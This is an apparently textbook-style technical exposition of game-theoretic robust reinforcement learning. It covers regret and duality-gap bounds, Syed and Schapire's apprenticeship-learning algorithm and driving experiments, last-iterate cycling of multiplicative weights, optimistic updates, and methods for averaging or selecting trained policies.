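$$R^{\text{pol}}_T+R^{\text{rew}}_T=\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle d,r_t\rangle-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle d_t,r\rangle.$$

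The next step uses linearity. A fixed $d$ earns $T\langle d,\bar r\rangle$ in total against the sequence of rewards, and a fixed $r$ gives the sequence of policies $T\langle\bar d,r\rangle$. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{R^{\text{pol}}_T+R^{\text{rew}}_T}{T}=\max_{d\in\mathcal D}\langle d,\bar r\rangle-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar d,r\rangle.$$

The last term is the worst-case payoff of the average iterate. Averaging matters because the reward player's regret is measured against one fixed reward across all $T$ policies, so it limits only how low their average payoff can be.

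It remains to compare the first term with $v$. Since $d^*$ earns at least $v$ under each $r_t$, it earns at least $v$ under their average, and the best policy for $\bar r$ earns at least as much as $d^*$. Therefore

$$v-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar d,r\rangle\;\le\;\frac{R^{\text{pol}}_T+R^{\text{rew}}_T}{T}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) starts a similar proof by swapping the maximum and minimum with von Neumann's theorem. The argument needs only the easy half of that theorem, that a player never gains by committing first. Because $\mathcal R$ is convex, the reward player can commit to $\bar r$, and every policy then earns at most $v$ plus the average regrets. Any disadvantage of committing first therefore vanishes as the average regrets go to zero, which proves the hard half of the theorem.

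The quantity on the right of the identity, before the comparison with $v$, is the duality gap. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) states the same identity for finite games. Because the identity is exact, a designer can check a finished training run without knowing $v$ or trusting a regret bound. The designer computes the best policy for $\bar r$ and the worst reward for $\bar d$. The difference between the two payoffs is an upper bound on how far the average iterate falls short of $v$.

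In the game where A earns 1 only under $r_1$ and B earns 1 only under $r_2$, suppose the reward player runs Hedge for 1,000 rounds with the recommended step size, and the policy player chooses the best policy for each round's mixture, with ties going to A. The mixture starts even, so the policy player chooses A. The reward player then shifts slightly towards $r_2$, the policy player chooses B, and the mixture returns to even. This cycle repeats until the end. The average policy is therefore an equal mixture of A and B, which guarantees the game's value of 1/2. The policy player has no regret, the reward player's total regret is 9.3, and the duality gap is 0.0093. The whole gap here comes from the averaged reward, which leans slightly towards $r_2$ and lets B earn 0.5093.

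The proof also works for improvement over a baseline, since subtracting $d_0$ leaves the payoff linear in each player's choice. It works for decision regret if the reward player randomizes over a finite list of candidate rewards, because the best return for each candidate is then a constant and the policy player can still plan for the averaged reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the scheme to payoffs that are convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. Its accuracy again depends on the two average regrets. Without linearity, the identity in the proof becomes an inequality in the direction the guarantee needs.

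### When one player best-responds

Only one of the players needs a no-regret algorithm. Suppose the policy player sees $r_t$ before moving and chooses the best policy for it. No fixed policy can earn more in any round, so $R^{\text{pol}}_T\le 0$ and only the reward player's regret remains in the bound. If planning stops at a policy within $\varepsilon_P$ of the best, the policy player's regret is at most $\varepsilon_P T$. With $N$ candidate rewards and returns between 0 and 1, a reward player that uses Hedge then gives

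$$v-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\langle\bar d,r\rangle\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+\varepsilon_P.$$

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. If the planner always misses the best return by 0.05, the guarantee stays 0.05 short of $v$ however long training runs.

The players can also swap roles, so that the reward player sees $d_t$ and picks the worst reward for it. The reward player then has no regret, and the policy player needs an algorithm that has low regret even against adversarially chosen rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm dual if the policy player best-responds and primal if the reward player does. Finding the worst reward in a finite list takes one inner product per candidate, whereas finding the best policy requires solving a full planning problem, or a full run of reinforcement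 learning if the agent has to learn by trial and error.

Neither player has to compute a best response. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021), each player takes one small no-regret step per round, so the policy changes gradually and no round requires solving a planning problem. The regret bound has a term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, even if the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and a term that is linear in the number of episodes but shrinks with more demonstrations.

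### From copying an expert to playing a game

The inequality first became a practical algorithm in apprenticeship learning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of $k$ known features of the state, such as whether a car has just hit another. Let $\mu(\pi)$ list the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ collects. The return is the same weighted sum of these totals. Because the paper also limits the size of the weights, a policy whose totals lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

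Their projection method keeps a mixture of the policies found so far, with feature totals $\bar\mu$. In each round it sets the reward weights to $\mu_E-\bar\mu$, where $\mu_E$ is the expert's list of totals, which rewards features the mixture has too little of and penalizes features it has too much of. It plans for that reward and computes the new policy's totals. It then moves $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through the old mixture and the new policy, and stops once the distance is at most $\varepsilon$. In the language of games, the reward player best-responds, because no other weight vector of the same length puts the mixture further behind the expert. The distance starts at no more than $\sqrt k/(1-\gamma)$, and each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$. The number of rounds is therefore at most of order

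$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

This method copies bad experts as faithfully as good ones. In one test, an experimenter drove for two minutes in a highway simulator and tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy also hit cars, averaging 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with 0.117 in the demonstration.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replace copying with a game over improvement. They require the reward weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know which direction of each feature is good. A feature that counts crashes, for example, goes in with a minus sign. The weights then form a probability distribution over $k$ candidate rewards, each of which rewards a single feature. If the features lie between −1 and 1, the algorithm works as follows:

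1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get $w_t$, the reward player's mixture. It defines one ordinary reward, $w_t\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features in state $s$.
3. Find a nearly optimal policy for that reward with any standard planning method.
4. Estimate the policy's feature totals $\mu_t$.
5. Multiply the weight of each feature $i$ by $\beta^{x_i}$, where $x_i=\big((1-\gamma)(\mu_t(i)-\mu_E(i))+2\big)/4$ and $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$.
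6. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 to 5, return the mixed policy that draws one of the $T$ policies with equal probability.

The constants in step 5 scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Since $\beta$ is below 1, the update reduces the weights most for features where the agent is furthest ahead of the expert, so the next planning step concentrates on the others. The algorithm needs only a planner and a way to compute feature totals, and it never writes out the full payoff table.

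Swamy and colleagues list this algorithm as primal, but it is dual by their own definition, because the policy player plans for each reward and the reward player runs multiplicative weights.

A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can list both the feature and its negative. The optimal policy then has to match the expert's total for that feature exactly. If it collected more, it would score below the expert on the negative copy, and the reward player would put all the weight on that copy. Syed points out that with a positive and a negative feature for every state, the class contains every reward up to scale, and the agent can only copy the expert.

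### The theorem and its error terms

Syed and Schapire leave the factor $(1-\gamma)$ out of the return, so returns lie between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be this return under the true reward, $\psi$ the mixed policy that the algorithm outputs, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy, $v^*$ the value of the improvement game and $m$ the number of demonstrations. Their theorem states that

$$V(\psi)\ge V(\pi_E)+v^*-\varepsilon$$

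with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

$$\varepsilon'\le\frac{\varepsilon-\big(2\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_P+2\varepsilon_H+2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)\big)}{3}.$$

The terms that make up the total error $\varepsilon$ come from different steps of the proof:

| Term | Source of error | Where it enters |
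|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_P$ | The planner misses the best policy | Once, as the policy player's regret |
| $2\varepsilon_F$ | Estimates of each policy's feature totals | Going from true totals to estimates and back |
| $2\varepsilon_H$ | Demonstrations end after finitely many steps | The expert's estimated totals replace the true ones, and later the true ones return |
| $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ | The true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features | Once in the agent's return and once in the expert's |
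| $3\varepsilon'$ | Finite rounds and finite demonstrations | Once for the reward player's regret, twice for sampling error in the expert's totals |

The features can be the largest source of error. If the closest weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by 0.01 in some state and $\gamma=0.9$, this error alone adds 0.2 to $\varepsilon$. The number of demonstrations needed is also large. For 10 features, $\varepsilon'=0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 120,000.

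Without an expert, the algorithm sets $\mu_E$ to zero and maximizes worst-case return. The guarantee becomes $V(\psi)\ge v^*-\varepsilon$, where $v^*$ is now the highest achievable worst-case return. The condition on demonstrations and $\varepsilon_H$ are no longer needed. This version is the game from the previous section, with the single-feature rewards as corners of the reward class.

Syed and Schapire add that if the designer wants a single policy, at least one of the $T$ policies in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee on its own. This is true for the actual reward, because an average cannot exceed every value in it. But which policy satisfies the guarantee depends on the reward, which nobody knows. In the game with A and B, A satisfies it under $r_1$ and B under $r_2$, so neither is safe to deploy alone. The designer can instead get a single robust policy by averaging the policies'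 occupancy measures and converting the result into a policy.

### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simulator of a three-lane highway with random traffic. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass, and each was 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. A second drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

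| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game algorithm, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game algorithm, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game algorithm, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

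The projection method reproduced both experts, and the game algorithm improved on both. The theorem predicts the improvement on the bad expert, because a policy can beat that expert on every feature at once, which makes $v^*$ positive.

The other two results are better than the theorem guarantees. No car can drive faster than the fast expert or leave the road less often, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over that expert. Copying it, with 1.1 collisions per second, would already have been optimal in the game. Without an expert, a car that drives slowly and safely scores 1/2 on all three features. A safe car at medium speed has the same worst-case score, because its collision and off-road scores are also 1/2.

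The likely explanation is that multiplicative weights never reduces a feature's weight to exactly zero, so improving a feature still adds to the planner's reward even when that feature doesn't determine the worst case. Syed proves a stronger result for some games, in which the algorithm finds a strategy that maximizes the worst payoff, then the second worst, and so on. The proof requires the payoffs under this strategy to differ across candidate rewards. It doesn't apply here because two features tie for the worst score in both experiments.

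### Features are cheap and accuracy is expensive

For $\varepsilon'=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem requires $T$ to be at least $45{,}000\ln k$. That is about 104,000 planning rounds for 10 features and about 311,000 for 1,000 features, so a hundred times as many features takes only three times as many rounds. Cutting $\varepsilon'$ to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by 100, to about 10 million for 10 features.

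The stated constant is too small for the published proof. Step 5 divides the payoffs by 4, but the proof in Syed's dissertation does not multiply by 4 when it converts the reward player's regret back into returns. Correcting this raises the required number of rounds by a factor of 16. The step size and sharper regret bound for Hedge given earlier remove most of that increase, requiring $T\ge 8\ln k/(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2$. The table compares these figures with the projection method's bound, derived from Abbeel and Ng's proof. The comparison assumes exact planning and exact knowledge of the expert's totals.

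| Sufficient number of rounds | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire, as stated | 104,000 | 311,000 |
| Syed and Schapire, corrected | 1.7 million | 5.0 million |
| Same game, tuned Hedge | 184,000 | 553,000 |
| Projection method | 1.2 million | 161 million |

With 10 features, the corrected bound is no better than the projection method's. It is better when there are many features, because the projection method's bound grows faster than the number of features $k$, while the other bounds grow with $\log k$.

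These worst-case figures assume a strict error tolerance of 0.1, which is only 0.5% of the range of returns here (−10 to 10). Allowing an error of 5% of the range lowers the tuned Hedge bound for 10 features to about 1,800 rounds. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng stopped after 30 rounds in all their driving tests and chose a policy by inspection, although they had no true reward to check it against.

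It makes sense for a designer to include many candidate rewards and settle for modest precision, because each extra candidate adds one weight to update per round, while extra precision requires solving many more planning problems. However, the logarithm is of the number of corners of the reward class, so it helps only if there are few enough corners to list.

### Faster rates from optimistic updates

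Hedge has to allow for losses that change completely from one round to the next. In training, the opponent is another learning algorithm, and if it changes slowly, the latest losses are a good forecast of the next ones. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the latest loss twice:

$$p_t(i)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\eta\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\ell_s(i)+\ell_{t-1}(i)\Big)\Big).$$

When both players do this, the sum of their regrets stops growing with $T$, and the duality gap shrinks at rate $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, works out the constants for payoffs between −1 and 1. For each round, take the largest change in any option's loss since the round before, counting the first losses as a change from zero, and let $\Delta_\ell$ be the sum of the squares. Let $\Delta_p$ be the same kind of sum for the player's own movement,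 measured in each round by adding up the sizes of the changes in all its probabilities. With $n$ options and $c$ between 0 and 1, the player's regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,\Delta_\ell}{2c}-\frac{(1-c)\,\Delta_p}{2\eta}.$$

The middle term is a cost for changes in the losses. The last term is a credit for the player's own movement. A player's losses change only when the opponent moves, and by no more than the opponent moves. So when we add the two players' bounds, each player's credit can pay for the cost it imposes on the other. With $\eta=c=1/2$ for both, the movement terms cancel completely. If the players have $m$ and $n$ options, this leaves

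$$R^{\text{pol}}_T+R^{\text{rew}}_T\le 2\ln(mn)+1.$$

The process with 20 states and 4 actions has $4^{20}$ deterministic policies. If the reward player has 10 candidates with returns between 0 and 1, then after rescaling the payoffs, optimistic learning needs at most 3,100 rounds to reach a duality gap of 0.01, while the bound for ordinary Hedge against an exact planner is 11,500 rounds. For a gap of 0.001, the bounds are 31,000 and 1.15 million. The designer knows how many options each player has, and if each player's step size accounts for the other's number of options, Tsuchiya's improved bound cuts the optimistic figures by almost half. However, the policy player could not store $4^{20}$ weights, so it would need an optimistic update on the 80 numbers of the occupancy measure, and that update has different constants.

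The cancellation requires both players to move gradually. A planner that best-responds can jump to a completely different policy after a tiny change in the reward, as in the alternation between A and B. This argument therefore does not show that making only the reward player optimistic in Syed and Schapire's algorithm gives the faster rate.

Gradual movement may not always be necessary. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies players who choose the single best option against the whole history, with the latest round counted twice. It proves that their total regret stays bounded in games with two options per player and a unique equilibrium in which both players mix. In the paper's experiments, total regret also stayed bounded over 10,000 rounds in games with 15 options per player. But if players alternate moves instead of counting the latest round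 twice, their regret in matching pennies (the game with A and B on a different scale) is of order at least $\sqrt T$ from nearly all starting points.

There is little room to improve on the $1/T$ rate. Tsuchiya's 2025 lower bound shows that the sum $2\ln(mn)$ is the best possible for optimistic Hedge at this step size, up to a constant, but a different algorithm might have done better. Tsuchiya (2026) closes most of that gap. For every pair of deterministic algorithms there is a payoff table on which the sum of the regrets after $T$ rounds is at least

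$$\tfrac{1}{12}\min\{T,\log_2\min\{m,n\}\}.$$

The proof builds the payoff table while the algorithms run. After each round, it adds a term that increases the regret without changing any earlier feedback, which is possible for about $\log_2\min\{m,n\}$ rounds. The bound also applies to reward games, since a process with one state, $m$ actions and $n$ candidate rewards can produce any payoff table. With 10 candidate rewards, the lower bound on total regret is only about 0.28, compared with an upper bound of 61 in the example above.

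These upper bounds assume that after every round each player learns the exact expected payoff of each of its options against the opponent's current mixture. The reward player can compute these payoffs from $d_t$, and the policy player needs only the averaged reward, so the assumption is reasonable when the process is known and small. The 2026 lower bound holds even if each player also sees the opponent's strategies and feedback.

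The fast rate is harder to get with sampled payoffs. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, considers a player who sees only a noisy payoff for the pair of options played. Nash regret is how far the player's total reward falls short of $T$ times the game value. If the player cannot see what the opponent chose, a shortfall of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable in some games where each player has two options. If the player can see this choice, Zhang's algorithm keeps the shortfall below a constant times $\log^2 T$ in any fixed finite game, though the constant depends on the payoff table. A designer who runs both players can always reveal the chosen reward to the policy player. But Nash regret depends on the opponent the player faced, so low Nash regret against a weak adversary does not show that the average policy is robust.

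## Why the last policy may not be robust

The robustness guarantee covers the average iterate, but training usually ends with a single set of network weights, and the designer deploys the last iterate, which is the policy those weights define. Low regret puts almost no limit on how badly that policy can do under the worst reward, because regret sums payoffs over all rounds and one bad round barely changes the sum.

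### The outward spiral

Take again the game where A earns 1 only under $r_1$ and B earns 1 only under $r_2$, and let both players use multiplicative weights. They move at the same time, each responding to the other's latest probabilities. With $p$ the probability of A and $q$ the probability of $r_1$, the updates are

$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+\eta(2q_t-1),\qquad \ln\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}-\eta(2p_t-1).$$

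If both players start at 1/2, nothing moves. A start at $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$ with $\eta=1$ gives the following play:

| Round | Probability of A | Probability of $r_1$ | Worst-case return of this policy | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

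While the policy player favors A, the reward player shifts towards $r_2$, which makes B the better policy. Once the policy player has moved to B, the reward player shifts back towards $r_1$. By round 15, play has circled the equilibrium once and ended up further from it. The policy in round 15 guarantees only 0.16, while the average of all 15 policies chooses A 52% of the time and guarantees 0.48. Stopping three rounds earlier would have given a policy that guarantees 0.43, so the quality of the last policy depends on when training stops.

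A step size of 1 is large, and smaller steps slow the spiral. But longer training does not help if the designer uses the step size recommended for Hedge, $\sqrt{8\ln 2/T}$. A longer run then has smaller steps but more of them, and the two effects cancel. From the same start, $p$ swings between 0.4 and 0.6 at first and roughly between 0.31 and 0.69 by the end, whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a million. *Hedging in games* (2020) proves a related lower bound of order $\eta\sqrt T$ on the distance from equilibrium after $T$ rounds of matching pennies.

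The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, added up over the two players:

$$D_t=\sum_i p^*(i)\ln\frac{p^*(i)}{p_t(i)}+\sum_j q^*(j)\ln\frac{q^*(j)}{q_t(j)},$$

where $p^*$ and $q^*$ are the equilibrium strategies. Substituting the multiplicative weights update and expanding in powers of $\eta$ gives

$$D_{t+1}-D_t\approx\eta\big(p_t^\top Mq^*-p^{*\top}Mq_t\big)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(Mq_t)+\mathrm{Var}_{q_t}(M^\top p_t)\big).$$

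If the equilibrium gives every option some probability, every policy earns $v$ against $q^*$, and $p^*$ earns $v$ under every reward. The term in $\eta$ is then $v-v=0$. This leaves the variance of each player's payoffs across its own options, which is positive unless they all have the same payoff. In continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps, the variance terms vanish and the distance stays constant, so play circles the equilibrium forever. With steps of any fixed size, each step slightly increases the distance.

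Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, shows that for step sizes up to 1/4, unless play starts at an equilibrium, the smallest probability on any option tends to zero, though which option has it can change. In two-player games whose only equilibrium uses every option, if the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall towards zero and recover infinitely often. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that players also drift outward if they use different step sizes, or even decreasing ones. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) shows that play with a constant step size is chaotic, so small differences at the start make later play unpredictable.

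A no-regret algorithm with lower regret does not necessarily remove the cycling. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study a family of continuous-time methods that includes multiplicative weights and gradient descent. These methods have average regret of order $1/t$, much lower than the usual $1/\sqrt t$. Yet when the equilibrium gives every option positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it. Here, that condition requires a single best policy against the worst case, which must be deterministic, and a single worst-case reward.

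The last policy may not be robust because the reward changes during training. In *Policy Optimization via Adv2*, Jonckheere, Mignacco and Stoltz (2023) prove that with a fixed reward and a table of states, the last policy approaches the best return under a broad class of no-regret algorithms, provided each policy's values are known exactly.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a cruder version of the loop in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. In his scheme, one program imitates a person while another learns to tell the imitator from the person. If the second program trains only on the imitator's current strategy, the two programs can loop indefinitely. Christiano recommends training against all earlier strategies with equal weight, plus a bonus for unpredictability, and notes that this amounts to multiplicative weights.

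Suppose both players in the boat race repeatedly choose the best response to the other's latest move. The policy player then circles the lagoon for two rounds, finishes the race for two rounds, and repeats this forever. Even the average policy guarantees only 0.5, because it circles half the time, while always finishing guarantees 0.83. Multiplicative weights brings the average policy's guarantee close to the optimal 0.86, but the last policy still cycles.

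### Keeping, merging or choosing policies

The designer can avoid relying on the last policy by using all the policies from training. The simplest way is to deploy the mixed policy, which has exactly the guaranteed return and works for neural networks because it doesn't require combining their weights.

Storing the mixture takes less space than the number of rounds suggests. Abbeel and Ng note that in a space of $k$ dimensions, any average of a long list of points is also a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of them. With 10 features, 11 of the policies, suitably weighted, can therefore match the feature totals of a mixture of 100,000. With $N$ candidate rewards, each policy's list of $N$ returns is a point in $N$ dimensions, so $N+1$ policies are enough. Finding the weights requires estimating every stored policy's return under every candidate. Whole episodes can also still go wrong under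 the mixed policy, as when the boat spends one episode in seven circling.

The designer can instead merge the list into one stochastic policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that this is exact if the designer averages the occupancy measures. If the mixture draws policy $\pi_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, and $d_j(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi_j$ visits state $s$, the merged policy is

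$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j\,d_j(s)\,\pi_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,d_j(s)}.$$

The merged policy averages the policies' action probabilities in each state, weighting each policy by how often it reaches that state. Because the merged policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, it has the same expected return under every reward. Merging requires no separate estimate of visit frequencies if the planner works with occupancy measures directly, as a linear program does. If the process is small enough for a linear program, the designer may not need repeated play at all. Syed and colleagues also solve the whole game as one linear program, which in their experiments was up to two orders of magnitude faster than the multiplicative weights algorithm.

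Neural networks have no such formula. Averaging the weights of several networks can produce a policy unrelated to theirs, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, a network with one input $s$ and two hidden units can compute $\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)$, which equals $s$. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the output sets the log-odds of an action, the averaged policy takes that action with probability 1/2 whatever the input.

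Averaging the networks' action probabilities avoids this problem but leaves out the visit frequencies $d_j(s)$, which are hard to estimate when there are too many states to list. A third option is to run the mixed policy, record what it does in each state, and train a new network to imitate the recorded actions. With unlimited data, suitable discounting and a network that can represent any policy, this recovers $\hat\pi$. A real network makes imitation errors, which the no-regret theorem does not cover. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) gives the difficulty of averaging networks as one reason for the interest in algorithms whose last iterate converges.

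Choosing one policy from the list avoids averaging. The list always contains a good policy for the true reward, but which one depends on that unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies and pick an acceptable one, and the reduction above limits the number to test to at most $k+1$. This relies on the tester's judgment in place of the unknown reward, which is reasonable when a failure is as obvious as a car driving on the grass, but much less so when it is rare or hard to recognize.

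If the class is small enough to check, the designer can instead compute each policy's worst-case return and keep the policy with the highest one. Among the 15 policies in the spiral above, this selects the one from round 4, which guarantees a return of 0.47. This method fails when the policy player best-responds, because every policy on the list is then A or B, and each guarantees only 0.

### Optimistic updates

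An optimistic update counts the latest round twice, which can turn the outward spiral inward. In the game above, with the same start and step size, optimistic multiplicative weights chooses A with probability 0.497 in round 15, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary version.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2019 that the last iterate of the optimistic algorithm converges if the equilibrium is unique and the step size small. In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues showed that the distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but this factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1. It was possible that a better analysis would remove this dependence. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that none can. For every sufficiently small $\delta$, they give a game with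 two options per player in which the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after about $1/\delta$ rounds. Written as a reward game with $\delta=0.01$, their example is:

| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.51 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 1 |

Always choosing B in this game guarantees 0.5, and the optimal mixture, which chooses A 49.5% of the time, guarantees only 0.505. In training, the policy player first moves to B, which makes $r_1$ the more damaging reward, so the reward player moves almost entirely to $r_1$. A is better by only 0.01 under $r_1$, so the policy player drifts slowly back towards A. During this drift, the reward player keeps accumulating evidence that $r_1$ is the better choice. Once A's probability passes one half, $r_2$ becomes more damaging, but the reward player needs many rounds of contrary evidence before it switches. Until then, the policy player keeps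 moving towards A, and its guarantee falls well below 0.5. A smaller $\delta$ makes the drift slower and the accumulated evidence larger.

The example is also hard to simulate accurately. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, the probability of $r_1$ came within $e^{-50}$ of 1. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish such a number from 1, so they computed with 1,000 digits.

Cai and colleagues trace the slow convergence to the algorithm's use of the whole history of payoffs. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent instead takes a step from the current strategy and moves the result back to the nearest valid probabilities. Once an option's probability has reached 1, further evidence in its favor has no effect, so the player can switch away from it quickly. The last iterate has a duality gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ in every game of a given size, although the constant grows polynomially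 with the number of options rather than with its logarithm. Cai and colleagues see the same pattern in programs that solve large games such as poker, where a method later identified with gradient descent far outperforms an older one that uses the full history, even though their regret guarantees are similar.

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat et al., 2026) explains which games make the algorithm converge slowly. It shows that when the equilibrium is unique and uses every option, and the step size is small enough, each round reduces the distance $D_t$ by between $\eta^2/20$ and $5\eta^2/4$ times the variance of the players' payoffs. The same variance pushes ordinary multiplicative weights away from equilibrium. When each player chooses one option almost all the time, the variance becomes tiny because rarely chosen options contribute almost nothing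 to it. Progress then nearly stops, even if the players are far from equilibrium. This tends to happen when the equilibrium gives some option a very low probability.

Let $\delta$ now be the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove

$$D_t\le 2D_0\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{20}\,e^{-2\Lambda/\delta}\,t\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the starting point and $\sigma$ measures how strongly payoffs respond to a change of strategy. They also construct games in which the rate really is as slow as $e^{-1/\delta}$, up to constants. The factor $e^{1/\delta}$ is about 22,000 for $\delta=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ for $\delta=0.01$. A small $\sigma$ slows convergence separately, which matters for reward classes because two nearly identical candidates can make $\sigma$ small.

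The upper bound can be far too pessimistic for an easy game. In the game with A and B, where $\delta=1/2$ and $\sigma=1$, the theorem allows a step size of at most 1/252. With that step size and the starting point used above, the bound guarantees no progress until after more than 200 million rounds. The simulation used a much larger step size than the theorem allows and came close to equilibrium in 15 rounds. The formula is therefore little help in predicting how long a particular run will take, and a designer would do better to compute the duality gap of the current strategies.

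### Best, random and last iterates

Computing the gap in every round also lets the designer keep the best policy seen so far. For optimistic multiplicative weights, this can be much better than keeping the last. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025), the random iterate is the pair of strategies from a round picked uniformly at random, and its quality is the average of the duality gaps over all rounds. The table gives rates that hold for every game with two options per player and an equilibrium that uses all of them, if both players start with even probabilities:

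| Iterate | Duality gap after $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| Average | at most of order $1/T$ |
| Best | at most of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ |
| Random | at least of order $1/\log T$ in some games |
| Last | no rate that holds for every game |

The 2025 paper proved a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ for the best iterate, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved this to the rate shown. They conjecture that the improved rate also holds in larger games. They also prove that in some games every iterate stays far from equilibrium in Kullback–Leibler divergence throughout training. This matters little to the designer, who needs a good worst-case return rather than a particular strategy. In the game with payoffs of 0.51 and 0.50, always choosing B is far from the equilibrium mixture but guarantees almost the same return.

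The average and random rows differ even though the mixed policy also draws a round at random. The random iterate faces a separate worst-case reward for each draw, while the mixed policy faces one reward fixed before the draw. If a designer draws a policy once and deploys it permanently, its expected return under any fixed reward is the same as the mixed policy's, but every later episode depends on that one draw. If the draw is A, the agent earns nothing under $r_2$ in any episode.

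### Turning the average into the last iterate

Training can also be arranged so that the last iterate is the average. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, do this with a short procedure that works with any no-regret algorithm. In the reward game, the policy player runs as follows:

1. The no-regret algorithm proposes $d_t$.
2. The player uses the average of all proposals so far, $\bar d_t$.
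3. The player observes the reward player's average, $\bar r_t$.
4. It recovers the reward player's own latest proposal, $r_t=t\,\bar r_t-(t-1)\,\bar r_{t-1}$, and gives it to the no-regret algorithm.

The reward player does the same with the roles reversed. Both algorithms then receive the same feedback as if the players had used the proposals directly, so they produce the same sequence of proposals, and each player's strategy at round $t$ is the average of its proposals so far. The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly on its own, but with this change it has a duality gap of order $\log n/T$ in every game, where $n$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of options.

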